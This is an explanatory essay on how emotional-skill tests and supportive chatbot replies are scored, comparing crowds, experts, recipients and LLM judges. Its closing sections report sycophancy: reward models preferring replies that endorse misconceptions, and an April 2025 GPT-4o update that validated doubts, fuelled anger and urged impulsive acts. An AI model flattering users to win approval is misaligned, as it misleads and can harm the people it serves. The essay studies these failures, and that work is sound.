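Maul's example of a popular mistake is the smile people put on for a photograph. According to research by Paul Ekman and others, small muscles around the eyes contract in a smile of real enjoyment. A camera smile looks almost identical, but those muscles stay slack. If most people take it for happiness, a scoring key based on popular answers gives the most credit for "happy" and very little for the answer of an observer who noticed the eyes. Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, argue that the correct answer should come from the few people who can spot a fake smile.

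Mayer and colleagues had used smiles to argue the reverse, that the public as a whole can probably tell genuine ones from false ones. Both sides could be right, depending on the task. People may well pick the genuine smile when they see the two side by side, but they may call the camera smile happy when they have nothing to compare it with.

Later research raises doubts about the experts' rule too. Carnegie Mellon University describes an experiment in which volunteers performed various tasks and rated their emotions after each one. The researchers filmed spontaneous smiles, whereas most earlier studies had used posed smiles and still photographs. The muscles around the eyes were active in 90 per cent of the smiles that accompanied positive emotion. The rule about the eyes also requires those muscles to be much less active when people smile without pleasure, so this figure alone does not confirm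 it. MPI TalkLing's *To put a (fake) smile on one's face* reports that a smile's intensity and duration were more useful for detecting positive emotion, and that their usefulness depended on the task and the situation.

A panel that relied on the eyes could therefore have agreed unanimously on some wrong answers. The researchers could test the rule because they had asked the people who smiled what they were feeling, which they could not have learned from a larger panel or a poll. Agreement among experts, like agreement among the public, is evidence about what someone feels but does not prove it.

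### Replies to Maul

In *The validity of the MSCEIT*, Mayer, Salovey and Caruso (2012) defended their scoring methods. They reanalysed data from the 5,000 people on whom they had standardised the test, and argued that many published figures understate its reliability. But reliable scores can still be based on wrong answers. If a crowd takes every smile for the camera as a sign of happiness, its answers will be consistent even when the person smiling is unhappy.

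They also collected findings from four recent articles on how MSCEIT scores relate to scores on other tests. These findings are more relevant, because if people with high MSCEIT scores also do well on other tests that require emotional skill, the popular answers can't all be wrong. But the findings concern total scores, and a key with wrong answers to ten of the 141 items could still produce totals that correlate well with other tests. Those ten might be the items that best identify unusually perceptive people.

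Two of the critics from 2001 later defended the test. In *Casting the First Stone of Validity Standards*, MacCann, Matthews and Roberts (2012) took a less critical view of the MSCEIT and thought Maul's standards unrealistically high. Maul replied that Mayer and colleagues had largely missed the point, which was the need to explain what causes people to answer as they do. For the smile, the explanation might be that skilled observers notice the eyes and unskilled ones don't.

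The test's designers have since changed their position. In their account of the MSCEIT 2, Mayer and colleagues recall that they "initially argued" for a general consensus because emotional expressions and language had evolved. Their new panel discards items that have no clear answer. Discarding them makes sense only if correctness depends on something other than popularity, since even an unclear item has a most popular answer.

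### Why 21 people off the street would also match the public

If popularity is only evidence that an answer is correct, the expert key might serve as an independent check. But its correlation of 0.98 with the public's answers is weak confirmation because, as Maul pointed out, 21 randomly chosen members of the public would also be expected to match the public very closely.

If 40 per cent of the public choose a certain answer, the share in a random panel of 21 will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, much as it is for an answer that half of them choose. That is a large error on one item. But a person's score is an average over 141 items, and errors in different directions mostly cancel. If every item has an independent error of 0.107, the average has an error of only 0.107/√141, or about 0.009. Suppose also that people's average scores under the popular key have a standard deviation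 of 0.05. Their scores under the two keys will then correlate at about

0.05 / √(0.05² + 0.009²) ≈ 0.98

Mayer and colleagues reported the same figure for their experts. The standard deviation of 0.05 is an assumption, and a real panel's errors would cancel less completely because its members have habits such as avoiding the ends of a scale. Even so, a panel with no expertise could produce a very high correlation.

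Legree and colleagues also report that the credits the two keys gave to each answer correlated 0.91. A random panel's key should match the public's closely on items where the public mostly agrees, and less closely where it is divided. The reported 0.91 lies between the correlation of roughly 0.97 expected if the public splits 5, 5, 10, 70 and 10 per cent over five options and the roughly 0.79 expected if it splits 10, 20, 20, 40 and 10 per cent.

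The high correlation between the 21 researchers' answers and the public's can't show whether the researchers knew more than the public. Legree and colleagues propose that expertise narrows the spread of people's answers without moving the average. If they are right, a panel of experts would match the public closely, just as a panel without expertise would.

Agreement within the panel is better evidence. The researchers agreed with one another more than the public did, which a random panel would have no reason to do. But Maul noted that they agreed more on only three of the eight tasks: judging faces and the two tasks on understanding emotions. The public agreed more on the two tasks about using emotions to help thinking, and there was no significant difference on the pictures task or the two tasks about managing emotions. Managing emotions matters most for supportive replies, and the panel's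 agreement on those tasks gives no reason to think it knew more than the public.

Even about faces, researchers may agree partly because they have read the same studies. If those studies overstate what the muscles around the eyes reveal, the researchers will overstate it too.

### Checking the experts' answers item by item

Fiori and colleagues gave the French version of the MSCEIT to 729 people in Belgium and compared their scores under the expert and consensus keys. On 97 of the 141 items, the two sets of scores correlated above 0.90. On 12 items the correlation was negative or close to zero, because the experts and the public had favoured different answers. These disagreements barely showed in the scores for whole sections of the test, where the correlations were still between 0.94 and 0.99.

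Some of the 12 may be due to chance, since two almost equally popular answers can easily switch order in a panel of 21. But if the experts knew something that the public didn't, that knowledge would have mattered most on these items.

Fiori and colleagues also found that much of the agreement between experts and the public was about emotions that were absent. On 15 of the 20 face items and 28 of the 30 picture items, the most common answer was that the emotion was not present at all. Such agreement doesn't require much skill, since most people can tell, for example, that a beaming face shows no disgust.

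They then tested whether the most able people chose the answers that experts thought best. They gave 2 points for the experts' most common answer, 1 point for an answer next to it on the five-point scale, and 0 for any other answer. They used a statistical model to estimate each person's ability from all their answers, and then how likely people at each level of ability were to give each answer. On a good item, people of low ability tend to score 0, those of middling ability 1, and those of high ability 2.

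Many items didn't follow this pattern, and in several cases the answer experts judged best was not the one linked to the highest ability. The items were also so easy that they didn't separate good test-takers from average ones. The test was most informative about people more than one standard deviation below the mean, or roughly the bottom sixth.

These results give reason to doubt particular answers in the expert key, but they can't establish the right ones, because the model estimated ability from answers scored with that same key. The rest of the test could expose a few unrelated mistakes by the experts. But if the experts had all relied on the same mistaken theory of faces, test-takers who shared it would look the most able, and the faulty items would appear to work well.

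Fiori and colleagues suspect that the designers raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.98 by changing the test in ways that made experts and the public agree, perhaps making the items worse. They recommend choosing items on which the two groups differ somewhat. Such items would let experts show what they know, but a difference alone isn't enough to tell which group is right. That requires an outside check, such as the feelings that the smiling volunteers reported.

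### Three questions inside one rating

A rating of a supportive reply usually combines answers to three questions, and how far agreement makes an answer correct differs for each. In the earlier example of the message about the birthday dinner, a rater who scores the reply calling the sister cruel on a scale of 1 to 5 has to judge what the message's writer feels, how the writer will receive the reply, and whether it is what someone ought to say.

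Readers can agree about what a writer feels and still be wrong. A thousand of them might call a message angry when its writer mostly feels ashamed. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the emotions that writers said they felt with the labels that outsiders gave their texts. Human readers and language models both had significant difficulty identifying the writers' feelings, though the models almost always did better. Human readers did better when they were demographically similar to the writer, so some of a crowd's errors probably depend on who is in it, and adding more readers of the same kind wouldn't remove them.

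The writer has the most authority on what they feel, but can still be mistaken. As Barchard and Russell note, one can doubt the accuracy of a person's introspection. A counsellor might suspect shame in a writer who admits only to annoyance, and might be right. But the evidence would also have to come from the writer, perhaps from something they say or do later.

Judging how the writer will receive the reply means making a prediction, and the writer's reaction shows whether it was correct. Before the writer reacts, a crowd may provide better evidence than a panel, because its members can consult their own reactions to the same words. The question also partly resembles the colonial vocabulary test, since whether "I can't tell from here why she left you out" sounds careful or cold depends on how people in the writer's community use such phrases. No expert could show that the whole community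 has been hearing them wrongly, and raters from a different community might be as poor a guide as the Oxford professors.

Neither the writer's reaction nor the crowd's forecast of it determines what someone ought to say. The crowd may correctly predict that the writer will love a reply that calls the sister cruel, but the reply may still be wrong, because the sister may have had a reason that nobody in the conversation knows. A large majority of raters knows no more about her reason than a single rater does.

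Experts have a better claim to being right when the answer depends on consequences they have studied or seen, such as whether people who cut off a relative in anger tend to regret it. Their claim is weaker when the answer depends on values, such as how much a person owes a sister, or how much comfort tonight is worth if it makes a reconciliation less likely. Neither a counsellor's training nor the agreement of every other counsellor on the panel makes their view of family loyalty correct. The writer's wishes also count. If they only want to vent, that is a good reason to save the questions for later, but not to present a guess about the sister as a fact.

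A single overall rating hides how the rater weighed these questions. Suppose two raters agree on the following marks.

| Reply | Reads the writer's feelings well | Writer will like it | Ought to be said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the sister cruel | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Asks about her motives | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Two raters can agree on all six marks and still prefer different replies because they weight the questions differently. One gives 70 per cent of the weight to whether the writer will like the reply and 15 per cent to each of the other questions, so the reply that calls the sister cruel wins by 4.25 to 3.45. The other gives the 70 per cent to what ought to be said, so the reply that asks about her motives wins by 4.55 to 2.05. The three psychiatrists who put safety, seeking help and cultural context first may have disagreed partly for this reason, and more practice at reading emotions would not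 have made them agree.

Close agreement can be just as misleading. If a hundred raters all care most about whether the writer will like the reply, they will give similar scores, and kappa will be high. They may well be right about what the writer will like. But they have barely judged what the chatbot ought to say, so their scores can mislead a developer who uses them to decide that.

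## Do crowds and experts rate supportive replies alike?

Kumar and colleagues had crowds and experts rate the same replies from their 200 conversations (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). The crowd's ratings matched the experts' poorly, while a language model's ratings matched them about as well as the experts matched one another. Yet lay people and clinicians have often agreed on whether AI replies are more empathic than human ones.

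### Three kinds of rater on the same conversations

The conversations came in four sets of 50, each with its own rating scheme, for a total of 21 questions. Empathetic Dialogues consists of chats between paid online workers and has three questions, such as whether the replies showed an understanding of the other person's feelings. EPITOME has three questions about replies on Reddit's mental health forums. Perceived Empathy has nine about the human replies from Yin and colleagues' experiment on feeling heard. In Lend an Ear, people spent four minutes supporting a simulated partner with a problem at work, and raters answered six questions about the support they gave.

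The three experts co-wrote the paper. Two are senior professors of communication, and the third is a junior scholar who trained with one of them. Each gave 1,050 ratings. The crowds were small, ranging from one rater per conversation for EPITOME to between two and 11 for Lend an Ear. Kumar and colleagues averaged the crowd ratings. They also tested three language models, which agreed with one another about as closely as the experts did, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the main comparison.

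Across the 21 questions, the median weighted kappa between pairs of experts was 0.58. Compared with the middle of the three experts' ratings, Gemini's ratings had a median kappa of 0.60 and the crowd's had 0.33. (The preprint's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but the 21 values it lists have a median of 0.33.) Gemini's slightly higher kappa doesn't make it better than an expert, because the middle of three ratings is more stable than one person's rating. Agreement also varied widely between questions, which the medians don't show.

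| What raters judged | Experts with one another | Experts with Gemini | Experts with the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Exploring the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Making the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Communicating an understanding | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
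| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Experts agreed most about things a reader can point to, such as a question or a piece of advice, and much less about whether a reply communicated an understanding of the other person. The crowd did poorly even on some of the visible things, including practical advice, where kappa was 0.34. Noticing practical advice takes no training in communication, which suggests that lack of expertise isn't the whole explanation. Kumar and colleagues mention that crowd raters may have put in less effort.

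Many of the questions also overlap. Kumar and colleagues measured this with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in one question's answers that the other answers in the set can predict. A factor above 10 means that this share exceeds 90 per cent. For the experts' answers, the factor was above 10 on all three Empathetic Dialogues questions and on eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions. Experts who thought a reply would make someone feel validated apparently also thought it would make them feel accepted and cared for, so the nine questions may record little more than one overall impression. This overlap doesn't explain the gap between crowd and experts, because removing the Perceived Empathy questions raises the crowd's median only from 0.33 to 0.36.

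### What the crowd saw differently

The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one Lend an Ear conversation, for example, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts counted this as dismissing the partner's emotions, because it treats a personal trouble as something that happens to everyone. One crowd rater agreed, but another cited the same sentence as validating emotions, a third as encouraging the partner to say more, and a fourth as demonstrating understanding. The experts found no encouragement to say more and no demonstration of understanding anywhere in the conversation, but the crowd rated these 2 and 3 out of 5.

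Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay raters believe "it's the thought that counts" and give credit for what the supporter seems to have meant. The experts rated what the supporter wrote. Both are reasonable ways to read a message from a friend, but the questions were mostly about the words.

The EPITOME raters had up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice ratings. Kumar and colleagues conclude that this didn't close the gap with experts, citing the question about exploring the person's experiences, where agreement was 0.51, against 0.76 among the experts. But on warmth and on communicating an understanding, the trained raters matched the experts' median rating at least as well as a typical pair of experts matched each other. They were still more generous, finding strong communication of understanding in 50 per cent of conversations, where the experts found it in 20 per cent.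 Raters weren't randomly assigned to training, and the EPITOME conversations are short, so the better agreement may have causes other than training.

### Why a larger crowd would help only so much

Averaging ratings is the usual way to deal with unreliable raters. Legree and colleagues argue that it can replace expertise when experts' ratings vary less than other people's but have the same average. In Kumar and colleagues' data, the two groups' averages differed.

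Suppose, with invented figures, that crowd raters overrate a certain reply by 0.8 points on average, and that individual ratings vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1.2. The typical error of the average of n ratings is then

√(0.8² + 1.2²/n)

The error is 1.44 points with one rater, 1.06 with three, 0.88 with eleven and 0.81 with a hundred. Going from three raters to a hundred removes only about a quarter of the error, and no crowd could bring it below 0.8.

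Kumar and colleagues found that the crowd's average consistently agreed less with the experts than the experts agreed with one another, and they infer that averaging doesn't solve the problem. The crowds were too small to establish this, because the typical Lend an Ear conversation had three crowd raters. In the example, noise still makes up over 40 per cent of the squared error with three raters. The crowd's higher ratings on 18 of 21 questions are better evidence for the inference, because adding more raters of the same kind would not lower them.

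If the crowd overrated every reply by the same amount, it would do little harm, because the ranking would still be right. Overrating only some kinds of reply is harder to correct. If raters add 1.5 points to a friendly brush-off and nothing to a careful question, the brush-off can come out ahead, and subtracting the crowd's average generosity from both won't reverse the order. The Lend an Ear conversations show signs of this. In 48 per cent of the conversations where the experts' median rating identified a dismissive reply, at least one crowd rater saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way.

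The size of the gap probably also depends on the task, which may be why lay participants recognised empathic replies well in Kumar and colleagues' later study. Someone may be able to tell that one reply is better than another without being able to rate on a five-point scale how much the supporter paraphrased.

### Crowds were closer to the recipients

One finding from Yin and colleagues' experiment favours the crowd. The people who received the replies had answered six of the nine Perceived Empathy questions themselves, including how understood and how cared for they felt. On those six, the median kappa for agreement with the recipients was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. The questions asked raters to judge how the reply would make the recipient feel, so on this set the experts did that less accurately than the crowd.

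Kumar and colleagues suggest that politeness may explain the crowd's success. Recipients mostly rated replies 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps because it seems rude to mark down a stranger who tried to help. If crowd raters were generous for the same reason, the two groups would give similar ratings without agreeing on which replies were better.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. With quadratic weights, and two sets of ratings that have the same standard deviation s,

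κ = r / (1 + d²/2s²)

where r is the correlation between the two sets and d is the difference between their averages. Suppose that the crowd and the experts are equally good at telling which replies recipients liked, with a correlation of 0.33 each, and that s is 1.5 points. If the crowd's average equals the recipients', its kappa is 0.33. If the experts' average is two points lower, theirs is 0.17, purely because they are stricter. To bring it down to 0.11, the experts would have to be three points lower, which is a great deal on a seven-point scale. Shared generosity could therefore account for much of the difference, but it would take a very large gap in strictness to account for all of it. Comparing the correlations directly would show how much is left.

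Neither group predicted the recipients' judgments well. If 0.33 is the best outsiders can do, their ratings are a poor substitute for asking the recipient.

### Ratings of AI replies

The supporters in all 200 conversations were human, so applying these results to AI replies is an inference. Strangers paid to chat for four minutes are often brief and clumsy, while language models more often go wrong by validating too much. Matthew Groh, one of the study's authors, gives "You did everything right, this had nothing to do with you" as an example in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*. The disagreement between crowds and experts could be larger or smaller for a sentence like that than for a stranger's clumsy reply.

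Several studies have compared AI replies with human ones, although most used only one kind of rater. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova and colleagues used only lay raters. For their third experiment, GPT-4 and five volunteers from Toronto crisis lines each replied to ten short descriptions of good and bad experiences. The 247 raters, recruited online, scored the AI replies 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the volunteers' replies 3.47. Raters chose the AI reply 74 per cent of the time when they didn't know who had written each reply, and 62 per cent of the time when the replies were correctly labelled.

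In a side comparison in the same paper, the crisis-line volunteers' replies scored no higher than replies by untrained people whom the researchers had picked for writing compassionately. The volunteers are trained for telephone calls, and that training may not help much in writing, or it may help in ways that lay raters don't notice. Only expert raters could have helped settle which explanation is right, and the experiment had none.

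Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, gave the humans a better chance. Thirteen experts, mostly clinical psychologists, wrote replies to 18 scenes from couple therapy, knowing that they were competing with ChatGPT. The experts voted for the best of one another's replies, and the research team picked the best of ChatGPT's. A panel of 830 American adults rated the selected replies on five questions, such as whether the reply was caring and whether a good therapist would say it. On a scale from 5 to 35, ChatGPT averaged 27.72 and the experts 26.12. The difference is about a third of a point per question, though Hatch and colleagues call it large.

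Health professionals have favoured AI replies too. In a 2023 study by John Ayers and others, summarised by Hatch and colleagues, three licensed professionals compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions on Reddit with answers by verified physicians. They preferred ChatGPT's answers 78.6 per cent of the time and rated them as more empathic. Lee, Suh and colleagues found the same preference in *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, where two groups of about 200 raters each read replies to posts about everyday troubles.

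Both lay people and clinicians may rate replies higher when they are longer. ChatGPT's answers were longer than the physicians' in the Ayers study and nearly twice as long as the therapists' in Hatch and colleagues'. When Hatch and colleagues scored the replies for empathy with a text classifier, ChatGPT led by 0.75 standard deviations. Adjusting for length and for the kinds of words used cut the lead to 0.25, though with only 36 replies the estimate is very uncertain. If both groups do reward length, their agreement is weaker evidence about empathy than it seems.

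### When patients and doctors rate the same replies

Comparing crowd ratings from one study with clinician ratings from another is risky because the replies differ too. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) avoided this by having 64 patients and 15 specialists rate the same answers to 100 questions from a German medical website. Neither group knew whether ChatGPT or a physician had written each answer. For empathy, the patients gave ChatGPT 4.18 out of 5 and the website's physicians 2.70, while the specialists gave them 4.49 and 3.07. ChatGPT therefore led by 1.48 points among patients and 1.42 among specialists, and the specialists rated both sources higher than the patients did.

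This is compatible with the poor agreement that Kumar and colleagues found, because a crowd can judge well which of two sources sounds warmer even if it judges particular replies badly. Kumar and colleagues' kappas measure whether raters agree about each reply, and most of those replies were written by strangers and are fairly alike. Armbruster and colleagues compared averages over many answers from two very different sources. Averaging largely cancels random errors, and comparing the averages largely cancels any generosity that raters show equally to both sources.

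Patients and specialists differed on safety. Of ChatGPT's 100 answers, 16 were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one specialist, usually because they recommended too much or too little treatment or explained too little. The specialists rated the flagged answers less useful than the rest (3.93 against 4.59), while the patients rated both kinds alike. Recognising one of the dangers required knowing that gallstones larger than 3 centimetres carry a higher risk of cancer, which few patients would know.

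Armbruster and colleagues call the patients' failure alarming, but part of the contrast between patients and specialists was bound to appear, because the specialists who flagged an answer as harmful also rated its usefulness and were unlikely to call it very useful. In 15 of the 16 cases, only one of the three specialists had flagged the answer, so the patients missed something that most of the specialists hadn't reported either.

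Other medical comparisons are more mixed and suggest that lay people don't favour AI in every setting. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, physicians saw no difference in empathy between ChatGPT's and doctors' answers about bowel disease, while patients found the doctors' answers more empathetic. On accuracy, physicians favoured the doctors and patients favoured ChatGPT. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel judged answers to people with cancer. When the messages concerned medical decisions, the panel rated about half of the physicians' answers mostly trustworthy, compared with 12 per cent of the chatbot's.

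*Clinical Performance and Communication Skills of ChatGPT Versus Physicians in Emergency Medicine* reports a much larger difference between ChatGPT and physicians in an expert's ratings than in a simulated patient's. A professor who graded the simulated consultations gave ChatGPT 4.50 for empathy and the physicians 1.75. The simulated patient rated ChatGPT only slightly higher in every category, and the difference was statistically significant only for how much the consultation had eased the patient's worries. Emergency physicians tend to be brisk, and a patient who expects this may not mind it, even though a grader with a checklist will mark it down.

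### Where LLM judges part from clinicians

Gemini's close match with the experts is encouraging for developers who rely on LLM judges. In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) put LLM judges through a harder test. They took 100 questions from a counselling forum and collected four answers to each, from three language models and an online therapist. A hundred mental health professionals rated the answers, five to each, without knowing who had written them.

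| Average expert rating | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Online therapists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 4.29 | 3.26 | 2.60 |
| Empathy (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 4.22 | 2.76 | 2.72 |
| Toxicity (1 to 5, lower is better) | 1.78 | 1.36 | 1.64 | 2.56 |
| Gave advice that needs a professional's assessment | 7% | 14% | 8% | 17% |

The professionals rated the therapists' answers lowest, even though these were the answers forum readers had voted for most often. This may be another difference between crowds and experts, but the professionals never saw the therapists' less popular answers and might have rated those even lower.

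Nine LLM judges then rated the same answers on the same criteria, and most gave higher scores than the professionals did. All nine gave every answer the lowest possible toxicity score, including answers that the professionals had found dismissive or harmful. Most identified none of the toxic or factually wrong sentences that at least two professionals had flagged.

Li and colleagues also report that the judges ranked the four sources differently from the professionals, except for GPT-5. The example they stress is weak. Every judge rated Gemini 1.5 Pro above GPT-4 for overall quality while the professionals rated it below, but the professionals' averages were nearly tied, at 3.26 and 3.28.

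For a second test, ten professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke particular failures, such as speculating about symptoms or sounding apathetic. Five other professionals and eight LLM judges then checked nine models' answers for the failure each question was meant to provoke. The judges were right 63 to 74 per cent of the time. Averaged over the models and types of failure, the professionals found the failure in about 26 per cent of the answers, so a judge that never reported one would have been right about 74 per cent of the time. The judges caught some failures, but their false alarms offset the gain in accuracy.

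Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, found that LLM judges are better at ranking models than at scoring them. Three people with psychiatric training and four LLM judges rated ten replies to each of 1,000 people seeking support. The LLM judges overrated empathy by 0.58 to 0.82 points out of 5, more than almost any other quality. They still ranked the models in much the same order as the experts did. Their intraclass correlations for consistency, which ignore differences in strictness, were at least 0.83. These correlations had wide uncertainty ranges because each judge ranked only nine models.

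For safety, even the ranking was unreliable, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.69. Badawi and colleagues suggest that judging safety takes expertise that the judging models lack. Another possible explanation is that the experts' average safety scores for all nine models fell between 4.46 and 4.96, which left little difference for any judge to detect. A set of replies that included more dangerous ones would be a better test.

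Using several models as judges doesn't necessarily help, because combining their ratings, like combining a crowd's, reduces the errors that differ between them but not the ones they share. In Flathers and colleagues' tests on mental health conversations, judges from three companies ranked 20 models almost identically. Kendall's tau, a measure of how similar two rankings are, was at least 0.92, so any two judges agreed on the order of at least about 96 per cent of pairs. This suggests that the judges weren't favouring their own companies' models, but judges that all overlook toxicity would also agree with one another. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes "juries" of three or more models that vote or average their scores, and cites one medical study in which a jury agreed with clinicians better than the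 clinicians agreed among themselves.

### A third standard or a copy of one?

The LLM judge that Kumar and colleagues used seems to have been closer to a copy of the experts than to a third authority alongside experts and crowds. They gave it several pages of guidance based on their reading of the literature, along with three conversations that the experts had already scored. Under that guidance, for example, a supporter should acknowledge feelings before solving problems and ask permission before giving advice. The crowd raters had the same questions but little or none of that help. Gemini's lead over the crowd may therefore come partly from having been told what the experts were looking for.

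Gemini tended to agree closely with the experts on questions where they agreed closely with one another. Across questions, the kappas for agreement among experts had a correlation of 0.67 with those for Gemini's agreement with the experts, compared with 0.17 for the crowd's. As Groh says in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026), "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is." The same model might well imitate a crowd instead if it were given a different rating scheme and examples scored by lay people.

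On average, the models' ratings fell between the experts' and the crowd's, so they were still more generous than the experts, which the guidance should have discouraged. All three models were poor at recognising dismissed emotions, with kappas between 0.11 and 0.14 in a comparison of prompts, and asking them to reason step by step made them slightly worse. This judgment matters most to a developer who wants to know whether a chatbot brushes people off. The choice of prompt made a bigger difference when GPT-4o rated whether supporters had shown understanding. Its agreement with the experts was 0.39 when it saw scored examples and 0.13 when it reasoned step by step.

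Published agreement figures also depend on how researchers calculate them. Many use the F1 score, which balances the cases a judge misses against its false alarms. They can calculate it on the full rating scale or first divide the scale into "yes" and "no". Kumar and colleagues compared one expert with the crowd on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted. On the full seven-point scale, the F1 score was 16.4 out of 100. Dividing the scale in two gave scores from 45 to 94.7 for the same ratings, depending on where the line fell. A developer could make an unreliable judge look excellent by choosing the dividing line after seeing the results.

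An LLM judge would be a standard in its own right if we had a reason to believe it when it disagrees with everyone else. We have such a reason to believe recipients, who know how the reply made them feel, and sometimes clinicians, who have seen what happened to people in similar trouble. When Gemini doesn't flag "we all wish things were different" as dismissive, nobody takes this as evidence that the experts were wrong, and a developer would rewrite the prompt. A model could in principle detect something the experts had missed, but showing this would require evidence from outside the ratings, such as what the recipient said or did afterwards.

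## Does scoring by approval reward flattery?

An LLM judge applies whatever standard its developers give it. When developers train a chatbot on its users' reactions, the standard is approval. This could make the chatbot more flattering even if no user asks for flattery and no developer intends it.

### How a mild preference grows

In preference training, the reward model that predicts people's ratings gives credit for anything that tends to raise them, and the chatbot learns to produce more of it. Suppose that, with quality and agreement each scored from 0 to 10,

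approval = quality + ½ × agreement with the user

Suppose two replies are written to the message about the birthday dinner. One asks about the sister's motives and might have a quality of 7 and an agreement of 2, so its approval is 7 + 1 = 8. The other calls the sister cruel and might have a quality of 5 and an agreement of 8, so its approval is 5 + 4 = 9. Training favours the second reply, although its quality is lower.

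The users in this example care twice as much about quality as about agreement. The worse reply still gets the higher score because it is 2 points lower on quality but 6 points higher on agreement. It would do so whenever users cared more than a third as much about agreement as about quality. Such cases may be common, since it is probably easier to make a model more agreeable than to make it wiser.

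Suppose a model's possible replies vary three times as much in agreement as in quality, and that the two are unrelated. Approval then has a correlation of 0.83 with agreement and 0.55 with quality. A reply two standard deviations above average in approval will typically be about 1.7 standard deviations above average in agreement and 1.1 in quality. The problem is hard to notice because both go up. A developer who compares the new model with the old one will find that users like it more and that many of its replies are better.

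### Agreement in preference data

How closely real training resembles this example depends on how much raters value agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful of two. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply the workers chose. The effect was modest, because no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Other things being equal, the workers also favoured truthful replies.

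Sharma and colleagues then wrote messages stating 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored a reply that endorsed the misconception above a brief correction 95 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the model's bias towards agreement, because the correction gave no explanation, while a similar reward model had picked the endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but still scored the endorsement higher 45 per cent of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Human raters also tended to prefer explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

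Those human raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and they couldn't look anything up. Their mistakes show that a well-written falsehood can persuade someone who didn't already believe it, which is different from a user enjoying being told they were right.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three datasets in which different kinds of people had chosen between replies. A language model rated each reply on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing what they had said, and classified whether the user's claim was valid. Each gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

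| Dataset | Who chose | Gap in all comparisons | Gap when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers imagining that they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, recruited to study diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps were small, and in all three datasets the two replies were most often equally agreeable. The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate. In HH-RLHF, the source of Sharma and colleagues' 15,000 pairs, the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims. Some of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore have been a preference for replies that agreed with people who were right.

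In the last column, which is closest to the message about the sister, users voting for themselves favoured agreement much more than crowd workers imagining themselves as the user. We would expect this if people like agreement mainly when someone is agreeing with them. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that all of these affect the result, so the voters' personal stake may explain only some of the difference.

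### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

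Before release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used the model. These users seemed to like it. The company's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the experts' unease and released the update, which it later said was "the wrong call".

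The episode is weaker evidence for expert judgement than it first appears. The testers were experienced model designers, not clinicians. They did not explicitly identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. User feedback after the release also helped expose the problem and persuade OpenAI to withdraw the update. People who rate single replies in a test may miss a pattern that becomes obvious to users over a weekend, especially if those users can compare experiences.

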